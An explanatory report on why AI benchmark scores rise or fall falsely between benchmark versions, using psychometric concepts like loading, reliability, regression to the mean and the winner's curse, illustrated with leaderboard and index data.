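# False gains and declines between benchmark versions, and how to compare versions fairly

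## What is being compared when a benchmark gets a new version?

A benchmark for AI models is a set of tasks together with a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Benchmarks become less useful as models reach the top of the scale, questions end up in training data, and users discover mistakes in the answer key. The maintainers then release a new version, usually under the old name with a higher number, and scores from both versions appear in the same charts. Examination boards have long had the same problem of comparing scores from different versions, because a school-leaving test can't use the same questions every year. Most of the theory for making these comparisons comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities with tests.

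OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within a week, the model had two quite different scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI reported a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index as a weighted average of ten evaluations, reported a score of 53 on version 4.3.

An eight-point difference could have several causes. OpenAI could have changed the model in the meantime, though nothing in either announcement suggests this. The tasks could have become harder, in which case other models should lose points too. The tasks could also require a different mix of skills, since 40% of the weight in version 4.3 comes from evaluations or task sets that were not in version 4.1.1. Some of the difference could also be luck, because a language model rarely produces the same long answer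 twice. A few terms are needed to distinguish these causes.

### From ability to score

Testers call one complete version of a test a *form*. An AI benchmark's form includes the questions, the grader and the software that runs the model, so two organisations can use the same questions and still have different forms. This probably happened with Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out at a computer's command line. OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its competitor Anthropic. Artificial Analysis reports 59.1% and 52.0% for the same version of the benchmark, which widens Astra's lead from about two points to about seven.

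The *ability* is what the makers of a form want to measure, and nobody observes it directly. For an arithmetic test, it is skill at arithmetic. For a broad index, it is harder to say, and Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, observes that benchmark makers seldom define what they are measuring as carefully as makers of tests for people do. Treating the ability as a single number is a simplification that suits a narrow coding test better than an average of ten evaluations.

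The *observed score* is what comes out of an actual run. Suppose a model solves 40 of 66 tasks on Monday and 37 on Tuesday, with nothing altered in between. The difference of three tasks is *random error*. Classical test theory, the usual starting point in psychometrics, writes

*X* = *T* + *E*

where *X* is the observed score, *T* the true score (the average over endless repetitions of the same form) and *E* the random error. *Reliability*, as Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, define it, is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If scores in a group of models have a variance of 100 and random error makes up 16 of it, reliability is 0.84.

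Federiakin regards reliability as a minor worry for AI benchmarks because a very long test averages the error away. That is surely right for MMLU, a knowledge test with 15,908 questions, but less obviously so for the newer agentic benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, for a total of 198 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the success rate is 59%, chance variation between such 198-attempt runs can have a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points.

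Even a perfectly reliable score need not be a good reading of the ability. A fuller equation shows why:

*X* = *c* + *bθ* + *u* + *e*

Here *θ* is the ability, *c* is a constant that reflects how easy the form is, *e* is random error, and *u* is the effect of anything else about a model that consistently raises or lowers its score on this form. Training a model inside the software that the form uses will raise its *u*. Because this advantage recurs on every run, it is part of the true score and adds to the reliability, even though it is separate from the ability.

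The remaining letter, *b*, is the *slope*, the number of points the expected score rises for each unit of ability. With a slope of 4, a model two units higher in ability than another has an expected score eight points higher. In item response theory, a family of models that predicts each answer from the test taker's ability and the properties of the question, the slope is called discrimination. Questions differ in slope as well as in difficulty, as Federiakin points out, and a plain average of correct answers ignores both.

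A slope can also flatten towards the top of a form. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the six models in OpenAI's comparison all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same six range from 19.1% to 57.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second on the science questions but last on the terminal tasks, 18 points behind the next model. The GPQA Diamond scores are so close to the maximum that small errors are enough to reorder all six models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index with task sets that "better separate frontier models", it in effect claimed a steeper slope at the upper end.

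The *loading* is the correlation between scores on a form and the ability, in a stated group of models or people. If ability, *u* and random error vary independently, it equals the slope times the standard deviation of ability, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

*λ* = *b* · *σ*(*θ*) / *σ*(*X*)

If the slope is again 4 and the group's ability has a standard deviation of 2, ability contributes (4 × 2)² = 64 to the variance of the scores. If *u* contributes 20 and random error 16, the total variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The loading is then 8/10, or 0.8, and the reliability is (64 + 20)/100, or 0.84. The square of the loading, here 0.64, can never exceed the reliability, but it can be much lower. A form with a large *u* will give repeatable scores that are a poor measure of the ability.

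### Standardised scores and the reference group

A point on one version of a benchmark is not equivalent to a point on another. A *standardised score* removes the units by subtracting a reference group's mean from the raw score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe standardisation in much the same way, as comparing an individual result with a norm group. Five models have published scores on both versions of the index, so they can serve as a small reference group. Their mean is 62.6 on version 4.1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and 50.8 on version 4.3, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

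| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Standardised | Version 4.3 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | +1.8 | 53 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | +0.3 | 51 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | −0.3 | 50 | −0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | −0.8 | 53 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | −1.0 | 47 | −1.7 |

All five models lost points, about twelve on average. Astra lost the fewest, so its standardised score rose by almost two standard deviations even though its raw score fell by eight points. The reference group is unreliable because it has only five models and their scores on the newer version are rounded to whole points, so the exact values deserve no weight. But the raw and standardised scores would move in opposite directions even without the rounding.

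None of this works unless the reference group stays the same. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis also lists three open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 42, 40 and 36. Adding them to the five lowers the mean to 46.5 and raises the standard deviation to 6.0. GPT-5.6 Sol still scores 47, but it moves from 1.7 standard deviations below the mean to slightly above it. If a leaderboard standardises against all the models it currently lists, its old standardised scores will change whenever a model is added or removed.

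### Why a loading belongs to a form in a group

In standardised units, the loading *λ* replaces the slope. A model whose ability is one standard deviation above the group's mean has an expected score *λ* standard deviations above the group's mean on the form. The value of *λ* changes with the models in the group, so it is not a fixed property of the benchmark like the number of questions.

The loading and reliability change if the form from the example is given only to frontier models, whose ability has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. The slope is still 4, and *u* and random error vary as before, so ability now contributes 16 to a total variance of 52. The loading falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and the reliability from 0.84 to 0.69, even though the questions are the same.

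Cooper and colleagues point out that such figures describe the scores a test yields in a particular setting, not the test itself. They use data from the AX-CPT, a test of mental control in which people give one response to the letter X when it follows an A and another to every other combination. Researchers gave identical versions to people with schizophrenia and to matched controls. The controls were more accurate, and their accuracy varied less. Cooper and colleagues then correlated accuracy with performance on a memory test in 89 patients and 117 controls. All twelve correlations were higher among the patients, four significantly, and the widest gap was 0.39 for patients against 0.07 for controls.

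These are correlations with another test, not loadings, which nobody can observe directly. Reliability alone doesn't explain the gap. Given the reliabilities of the two tests, that pair of correlations could have reached 0.82 among patients and 0.74 among controls, a much smaller difference than the observed one. The rest may be due to the narrower spread of true scores among the controls, or the two populations may really differ in how control and memory are related.

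For AI, the warning applies most at the frontier, where readers care most about how models rank. The five models in the table score within five points of one another on version 4.1.1. A form that ranks models well across the whole market may have a much lower loading among those five.

### What a new version can change

The version history in the index's methodology, also from Artificial Analysis, includes examples of nearly everything that can change. Version 4.3 replaced the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the 66 of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and switched the software that runs the model on them from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent. With version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key to its test of reasoning over long documents. A month earlier, it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model that grades answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of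 difficult academic questions.

A scoring rule can matter more than any of these. AutomationBench-AA, which version 4.3 added, consists of 657 office workflows. Astra scores 68.5% if each workflow earns credit for the share of objectives completed, with zero for any breach of a safety condition. The same actions score 41.6% if only workflows that meet every objective without a breach earn credit.

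The effect of limits on time and length is harder to see. Until version 4.2, Artificial Analysis allowed 60 seconds to check a program in SciCode, a scientific coding test, and marked slow but correct code as wrong. It now allows 300 seconds. OpenAI announced a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting recent browser vulnerabilities. In a footnote, it attributes that score to a cap of 300 turns and adds that the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

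A change in a model's reasoning effort can be mistaken for a change of benchmark version, although no version number records it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, whose categories match version 5 of the index, gives the model a third score, 57, at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis reports 43 at low effort. This 14-point gap between settings on one version is wider than the gap between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, so a comparison of versions has to keep the setting the same.

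### Three comparisons that look alike

*One model on two forms.* The model stays constant, so any difference beyond random error comes from the form. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and 60.9 on version 4.1.1. The two scores are separated by the change of graders and an update to one set of tasks, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings. Sol's gain of about two points fits that description. Neither this gain nor the eight points missing from Astra's score reflects a change in the models themselves.

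Comparing Sol's 60.9 with Astra's 53 changes both the model and the form, so those two scores can't show whether Astra, OpenAI's newer model, is weaker. Scores for both models on both forms (a crossed design) at least let us compare the leads. Astra led Sol by 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, so at launch Artificial Analysis described the two models' performance on the index as similar, in an assessment reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. By September 9, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a 6-point lead on version 4.3. If the new form had lowered both scores by the same number of points, the lead would not have changed, so the new form must have affected the two models differently. The four scores can't show whether version 4.3 corrects an earlier underestimate of Astra or overestimates it.

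*A trend that runs across forms.* The news item *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index in January 2026 with 51. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63, and Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead of version 4.3 in September with 53. A line through these three scores makes the frontier appear to rise steeply and then lose most of the gain within weeks. Yet Opus 5 scores only 51 on version 4.3, behind both September leaders. This matches GPT-5.2's January score only by coincidence, since the two versions use different scales, and is not evidence that the two models are equally able.

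This report calls a rise in score between forms a *pseudogain*, and a fall a *pseudodecline*, when the ability stays the same. The established terms refer to causes. A *form effect* is the part of a score difference that comes from the form rather than the test taker. A *regression artefact* occurs when cases chosen for their extreme scores on one measure turn out to be less extreme on another. A *difference in discriminating power* means that one form spreads the same test takers further apart than the other does. If OpenAI left Astra unchanged that week, its change from 61 to 53 is a pseudodecline in raw points but a pseudogain in scores standardised against the five models in the table.

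## How can unequal correlation with ability produce a gain that is not there?

GPT-6 Astra lost eight points between two versions of the Artificial Analysis index, yet it moved up among the five models with scores on both. Some algebra is enough to separate the ways in which a change of form can produce such results. The expected score on form *f* of a model with ability *θ* is

*d_f* + *a_f* *θ*

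where *d* is the form's easiness and *a* its slope. These are the *c* and *b* of the earlier equation under letters more common in item response theory, with a subscript for the form. The equation leaves out luck and *u*, the model's other advantages on a form, which come back in later.

### Easiness, slope and real change

Suppose a model takes form A, and takes form B after its ability has changed by Δ*θ*. Its expected score is *d_A* + *a_A* *θ* on form A and *d_B* + *a_B*(*θ* + Δ*θ*) on form B. The difference between them is

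change = (*d_B* − *d_A*) + (*a_B* − *a_A*)*θ* + *a_B* Δ*θ*

The difference in easiness is the same for every model. The effect of the difference in slope grows with a model's distance from zero ability and has opposite signs above and below zero. Only the term with Δ*θ* reflects a change in the model. If Δ*θ* is zero, any remaining difference is a form effect, which appears as a pseudogain if it is positive and a pseudodecline if it is negative.

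Take a form A with an easiness of 40 and a slope of 4, and a harder form B with an easiness of 25 and a slope of 6. Zero is the average ability of the reference group. Three models whose ability stays the same have these expected scores:

| Ability | Form A | Form B | Due to easiness | Due to slope | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 48 | 37 | −15 | +4 | −11 |
| 0 | 40 | 25 | −15 | 0 | −15 |
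| −2 | 32 | 13 | −15 | −4 | −19 |

If the strongest model had gained one unit of ability before it took form B, its expected score would be 43 instead of 37. Someone who saw only the scores of 48 and 43 would still conclude that the model had got worse.

The split between easiness and slope depends partly on where zero is placed on the ability scale. If zero were set at the strongest model's ability, the easiness term would be −11 and the slope term would be zero for that model, but its total form effect would still be −11. The number of points attributed to a real improvement also depends on which form's slope is used, because one unit of ability adds six points on form B and only four on form A. Reporting the total form effect at a stated level of ability is therefore safer than saying how much of it comes from difficulty.

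### What the loading does to standardised scores

Standardising removes the easiness and puts the loading, *λ*, in place of the slope. If *z* is the model's ability in standard deviations from the group's mean, its expected standardised score is *λ_f* *z*, and the change between forms is

change = (*λ_B* − *λ_A*)*z* + *λ_B* Δ*z*

Suppose the loading is 0.6 on form A and 0.9 on form B. If a model's ability stays one standard deviation above the mean, its score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A model one standard deviation below the mean falls from −0.6 to −0.9, and a model at the mean stays at zero.

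The artefact can also hide real changes. If a model's ability falls from 1.0 to 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, its expected score still rises from 0.6 to 0.72. Its ability would have to fall to 0.67 before the expected gain disappeared. If a weak model's ability improves from −1.0 to −0.8, its expected score falls from −0.6 to −0.72.

The models move apart only when we sort them by ability, since standardised scores have a standard deviation of 1 on both forms by definition. On form A, ability accounts for 36% of the variance in scores (the square of 0.6), and luck and *u* account for the rest. On form B, ability accounts for 81%. Nobody can sort real models by their true ability, and sorting them by their scores on one form introduces regression toward the mean, a separate effect. But the movement should be visible between groups that differ in ability for known reasons, such as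 the large and small models of a single developer.

For a single model, chance and *u* usually hide the shift. Standardised scores scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 0.8 on form A and 0.44 on form B. If the deviations on the two forms are independent, one model's change has a standard deviation of 0.91 around the expected 0.3. Averaging over 25 such models reduces that standard deviation to 0.18, and the shift begins to be noticeable.

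A change in loading alone can't explain Astra's rise on the Artificial Analysis index. It can increase or reduce a model's expected distance from the mean, but it can't move the model from one side of the mean to the other. Astra went from below the five-model mean to above it, so luck or a different *u* must have contributed on at least one of the versions. A different *u* is plausible because so much of the newer version's weight comes from new tasks.

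### Equal slopes with unequal noise

Slope and loading often change together, but they don't have to. Suppose two forms have the same easiness and a slope of 4, and the group's ability has a standard deviation of 2. Ability alone gives the scores on each form a standard deviation of 8 points. On the first form, luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the total standard deviation is 8.9 and the loading is 0.9. On the second, luck adds 10.7 points, so the total is 13.3 and the loading is 0.6. A model one standard deviation above the average in ability is expected to score 8 points above the mean on both forms, but its expected standardised score is 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

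Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the same result for differences between groups. Random error doesn't bias the difference between two group means in raw points, but once we divide that difference by the standard deviation, it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If random error is all that separates scores from ability, the loading equals this square root, so loadings of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.81. With their formula, and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation takes about 155 test takers at a reliability of 0.81 and about 350 at 0.36. Poor reliability therefore matters for group comparisons, though they quote several published papers that claim it is harmless when researchers compare groups and not individuals.

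Noise can also reverse rankings. If two models are one standard deviation apart in ability and the errors are normally distributed, the weaker model scores higher about 7% of the time on a form with a loading of 0.9 and about 30% of the time on a form with a loading of 0.6.

The next table shows which comparisons suffer when two forms differ in only one respect.

| Only difference | One model's raw score | Raw gap between two models | Standardised score |
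|---|---|---|---|
| Easiness | Distorted | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Slope | Distorted, except at zero ability | Distorted | Unaffected |
| Loading | Unaffected on average | Unaffected on average | Distorted, except at the mean |

The slope row applies when the noise grows in proportion to the slope, which keeps the loading the same. If the slope rises but the noise does not, the loading also rises, and both the raw gaps and the standardised scores change.

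### Why gaps widen and narrow on a curve

A straight line can't describe percentages over the whole range, because no model scores below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory usually replaces it with an S-shaped logistic curve. For a question whose difficulty is zero on the ability scale, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*aθ*))

Suppose two models with abilities 0 and 1 take a form made up of such questions. At a slope of 1, their expected scores are 50% and 73%. At a slope of 2, they are 50% and 88%. The stronger model's lead grows from 23 to 38 points, although neither model has changed.

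A higher *a* can also narrow the gap between two models' scores. When *a* is 1, models with abilities 2 and 3 score 88% and 95%. When *a* is 2, they score 98.2% and 99.8%, so the gap shrinks from seven points to less than two. This happens because the steepness of the curve is *a* · *P*(1 − *P*), which falls as scores approach 100%. When *a* is 1, the steepness is 25 points per unit of ability where models get half the questions right, but less than five points where they get 95% right.

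Difficulty alone can therefore change a gap. If the questions become two units harder and the slope stays at 1, the models with abilities 2 and 3 score 50% and 73% instead of 88% and 95%. The table's rule that easiness doesn't affect gaps holds only where the curve is nearly straight. A harder successor to a nearly solved benchmark may show a large lead that already existed on the old version but was only a few points there because both scores were near the top of the scale.

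### The same artefact in clinical psychology

Clinical psychologists ran into this problem decades before language models existed. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every cognitive task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did exceptionally badly, hoping to identify a specific impairment. In *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit*, Chapman and Chapman (1973) argued that artefacts made most of these studies hard to interpret. They wrote that when two tests differ in reliability, the less able group will show a larger deficit on the more reliable one. A general weakness then looks like a specific weakness in whatever that test measures.

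Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the idea arose in a seminar with graduate students, when they began to suspect their own findings as well as other people's. They explained that the largest group differences occur on tasks with the greatest reliability and variance, which tend to consist of questions of medium difficulty. This fits the logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle.

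A steeper slope increases the variance of true scores and widens the gap in raw points. Reducing random error also makes a test more reliable, but it widens only the standardised gap, as Karvelis and Diaconescu's derivation implies. So the claim about reliability holds for standardised deficits, but for raw deficits it holds only when the extra reliability comes from a steeper slope.

Chapman and Chapman's remedy was to match the tasks before comparing the groups, with only healthy people as the standardisation group. The tasks should have the same reliability and the same shape of score distribution, and their questions should have the same mean, variance and distribution of difficulty. If the patients then do much worse on one of the matched tasks, the difference is harder to attribute to the tests. The equivalent for a benchmark would be to match the old and new questions on a fixed set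 of models, and then compare other models on them.

Matching takes work, and in 1978 the Chapmans suggested an index of a task's discriminating power, the variance of its true scores (the observed variance times the reliability). *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* used this index in a study of people in their first episode of schizophrenia. The patients had specific deficits on the AX-CPT, the test of mental control described earlier, but did relatively well on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. True-score variance was 2.74 for the critical trials of the AX-CPT and 15.76 for those of the Stroop task. On the Chapmans' account, an artefact should have produced the larger deficit on the Stroop task, so the researchers took these figures as evidence against an artefact.

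A later simulation weakens the case for that kind of check. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) describes simulations in which two groups of known ability took tests that varied in difficulty, reliability, variance and number of questions. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in the tests' actual discriminating power, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. How well it measured discriminating power also depended on the test's other properties.

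Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, object to matching itself because changing a task until its statistics match those of another also changes the mental processes it measures. They add that greater reliability can either raise or lower a test's power to separate groups.

In the earlier example, the loading was 0.80 and the reliability was 0.84. If *u* contributes 60 to the variance of the scores instead of 20, the reliability rises to 0.89 but the loading falls to 0.68. Matching two benchmark versions on reliability would not reveal this drop in loading.

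Green, Horan and Sugar (2012), in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?*, complain that researchers raise the Chapmans' argument even where it doesn't apply. It makes sense to use the argument selectively for benchmarks too, because when two models take the same form, a difference in slope between forms can't explain which of them scores higher.

### Evidence that AI benchmarks differ in loading

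Answers to individual questions give indirect evidence of a benchmark's loading. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks to 114 models, ranging from small open models to frontier systems. In four of the benchmarks, a model picks the best of several answers to a prompt. The other three consist of multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.

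As a first check, Land and Bikel correlated success on each question with success on the rest of its set. On the hardest level of MATH-MC, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, only 12 of 1,283 questions had a correlation of 0.2 or less. On the easy safety questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, 408 of 691 did. These correlations are not loadings, since the whole set could measure the wrong thing. But a set in which most questions correlate only weakly with the rest needs many more questions to measure any ability well.

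They also estimated a slope for each set, relative to the standard deviation of ability among the 114 models. RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard sets in each subject. In mathematics the slopes are 7.0, 10.4 and 14.2, and in coding they are 6.6, 8.8 and 15.0. Even within this one benchmark, the hard set's slope is about twice the easy set's in both subjects.

These estimates are rough. The value of 15.0 is just the upper limit that Land and Bikel allowed. On MATH-MC, level 3 has a slope of 3.9, while the levels on either side have slopes of 9.2 and 8.8, and the paper gives no reason for the dip. The slopes also come only from questions with a correlation above 0.2, so they leave out the harmful effect of the worst questions.

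### Wrong answer keys

Stronger models match a correct answer key more often than weaker models do, but they match a wrong key less often, so a question with a wrong key has a negative slope. If the question has two options, the wrong key reverses the sign of the slope without changing its size. If 10% of such questions have wrong keys and all are otherwise alike, the average slope is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80% of its proper value, and a ten-point gap between two models shrinks to eight points.

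Land and Bikel used this reversal to look for errors. Their curve for each question has a floor for guessing, a difficulty, a slope and a ceiling, which is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. They fitted the curve once with the ceiling at 100% and once at 0%, and flagged the question if the 0% version fitted better. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions left after filtering, or about 5%.

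The flagged questions make up less than 1% of GSM-MC, a set of school mathematics problems, but 32% of the hard chat questions in RM-Bench. If all of those RM-Bench questions had wrong keys and perfectly inverted curves, the slope of the set would be 36% of its proper value. This is an upper limit on the reduction, because some of the flagged questions have no single best answer and others have correct keys.

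One of the wrong keys marks as better an answer stating that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Land and Bikel read the flagged questions and traced many errors to mechanical rules. The hard chat questions often pair a very short "correct" answer with a detailed "incorrect" one, and the short answer can have so little detail that the other is better despite its planted mistake. Other errors came from older benchmarks because the makers of newer ones had copied the answers without checking them, so a new version can contain old mistakes even when its questions are new.

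Most of the evidence that the flags are correct comes from a language model, GPT-5.4. It read strong models' arguments for and against each key and judged 81% of the flagged questions wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding subjective ones, it judged 95% of the keys wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel. Removing it hardly changed the order of the flagged questions, but all strong models could share the same mistaken belief.

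On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions from the previous section, the method flagged six of 165 questions, even though Land and Bikel treated the expert-written keys as correct. On these six, weak models seem to guess almost at random while strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so the method can't distinguish the two causes from the models' answers alone. The distinction hardly matters for the slope, because the better models lose points in either case.

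### Guessing, floors and ceilings

A model that knows nothing will get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The curve then runs from 25% to 100% instead of 0% to 100%, which shrinks every gap by a quarter. The 23-point gap from the logistic example becomes 17 points with four options and less than 12 with two. Lucky guesses also add noise, so guessing lowers the loading as well as the slope.

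MMLU-Pro, a successor to the knowledge test MMLU, has up to ten answer options per question instead of four. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares samples of questions from the two tests and finds that a smaller share of the MMLU-Pro questions failed to separate strong models from weak ones. One would expect this from more options and more careful selection of questions, but different models took the two tests (66 older ones for MMLU and 72 newer ones for MMLU-Pro). MMLU-Pro kept this advantage at most levels of difficulty, though the difference between the groups of models could still explain part of it. The paper also finds that many MMLU-Pro questions are already very easy for the newer models.

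Questions that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, add nothing to the slope. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 questions, 8% of the total, because all the generative models gave the same answer, usually the correct one. If a third of a form's questions are like this, every gap between models in the overall percentage is a third smaller than on the remaining questions.

A study of the N-back memory test suggests how much this can matter. People see a series of items and say whether the current one matches the item a certain number of steps back. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* reports that most versions of the task suited the patients but were too easy for healthy participants. In simulations, tasks that mostly went back only one or two steps cut the standardised difference between the groups by up to half. An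 easy benchmark could likewise give more information about weaker models than about stronger ones.

### Few questions and noisy graders

Small benchmarks have lower loadings because luck with individual questions matters more. Suppose differences in ability give the scores of a group of frontier models a standard deviation of five points, and the models get about half the questions right. If success on each question is independent, 56 questions give a loading of 0.6 and 427 give a loading of 0.9. The number of questions alone can produce the pseudogain in the earlier example, where the loading goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Running the same questions again reduces the random error, but a model that happens to suit those questions will benefit every time, and that part of its luck belongs to *u*.

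Adding questions doesn't always make scores more reliable when another model grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks in which language models rate answers against a rubric. With one judge, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 questions, and no number of questions could raise it to 0.80. With two judges, 30 questions were enough for 0.75.

The instructions to the judges mattered even more. On the same prompts from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, the original grading procedure needed three judges to reach a reliability of 0.80, while a generic rubric needed 18. Two forms with the same questions can therefore have quite different loadings. Among ten current frontier models alone, differences between models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in ratings on three of four question sets.

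### Skills other than the one intended

Some scores depend on something other than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warned that groups may differ in familiarity with a task as well as in the ability it is supposed to measure. Silverstein (2008), in *Measuring Specific, Rather than Generalized, Cognitive Deficits and Maximizing Between-Group Effect Size*, gives sedation and low motivation as further examples in patients. Task familiarity, sedation and low motivation all belong to *u*.

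For language models, the unintended skill may be a preference for certain answers. A task in the bAbI benchmark tests basic deduction with stories in which one kind of animal is afraid of another. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that the task's questions fall into three clusters by how models answer them. One cluster contains only questions whose answer is "sheep", and another contains almost only questions whose answer is "wolf". Some models apparently tend to choose particular animals whatever the story says. A new version with more "wolf" answers and fewer "sheep" answers would raise the scores of models that prefer "wolf".

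Land and Bikel found a more practically important case among reward models, which rate answers during the training of other models. On the questions they had flagged in the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the probably wrong key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. The model may have seen these or similar questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because Skywork has not published the training data. If the benchmarks' maintainers corrected the keys, this model would lose more points than its competitors on those questions, even though its ability to recognise a good answer would not have changed.

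## How does choosing models or questions by their scores create false changes?

Unequal loadings shift scores even when nobody selects particular models, but people usually do. They follow last year's leader to the new version of a benchmark, and benchmark makers build new versions from questions that models got wrong. Choosing by score favours cases where luck affected the result, and that luck does not carry over to the next version.

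### Why high scores shrink on the next form

Suppose models take forms A and B, with scores standardised in one reference group, and *u* and random error are independent between the forms. Scores on form A correlate with ability at *λ_A*. If the relationship is a straight line, as it is when both are normally distributed, models that score *x* on form A have an average ability of *λ_A x*. Form B reflects that ability with its own loading, so their expected score there is

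*E*(B | A = *x*) = *λ_A* *λ_B* *x*

If form A has a loading of 0.6 and form B has a loading of 0.9, models picked for a score of 2 on form A have an average ability of 1.2 and an average score of 1.08 on form B. About 86% of them score lower on B than on A. Models picked for a score of −2 on A rise to an average of −1.08 on B. In both cases, the average on B is 0.54 times the score on A, where 0.54 is the product of the two loadings. The same factor applies when models are picked by their scores on B and then compared with their scores on A.

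In the previous section, the same two forms produced a pseudogain when a model with a known ability of 1 rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Here we start with the models' scores on form A rather than their abilities. A model with an ability of 1.2 has an expected score of only 0.72 on form A, so most models that scored 2 also had luck or a favourable *u*. A better form B reduces the fall but can't prevent it. If B's loading were also 0.6, these models would average 0.72 on it, and if B measured ability perfectly, they would average 1.2.

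Humphreys (1978) gives an example of the same effect in families. If IQ has a mean of 100 and the scores of parents and children correlate at 0.50, the children of parents who all have an IQ of 150 average 125. IQ still varies as much among all the children as among all the parents, because some children from other families have extreme scores. Likewise, the top scores on a new benchmark version can be as far from the mean as before, but different models will have some of them.

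Rerunning the old form shows only part of the problem, because *u* recurs there. On a rerun, a high score is multiplied on average by the reliability, while on a different form with an unrelated *u* and the same loading, it is multiplied by the square of the loading. The first section's form has a loading of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.84, so models picked for a score of 2 average 1.68 on a rerun and 1.28 on the different form.

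### The best of many variants

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of a winning score to overstate the winner's ability. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If a developer tests ten equally able variants of a model, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 1.5 standard errors above their shared ability. With 27 variants, it is 2.0 standard errors above.

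The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. As the paper discloses, many of its contributors work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

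To see what a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the operators of LMArena, objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, which is true. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so a 17-point difference between identical models is unremarkable. But the main argument still holds, because a developer that can choose which score to publish can get a higher one from ordinary noise alone.

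The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on a variance chosen for the simulation, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 independent scores lies about 2.2 standard errors above the average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about five points. With the standard error from the Aya experiment, the gain would be about 24 points. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant receives before the developer chooses one.

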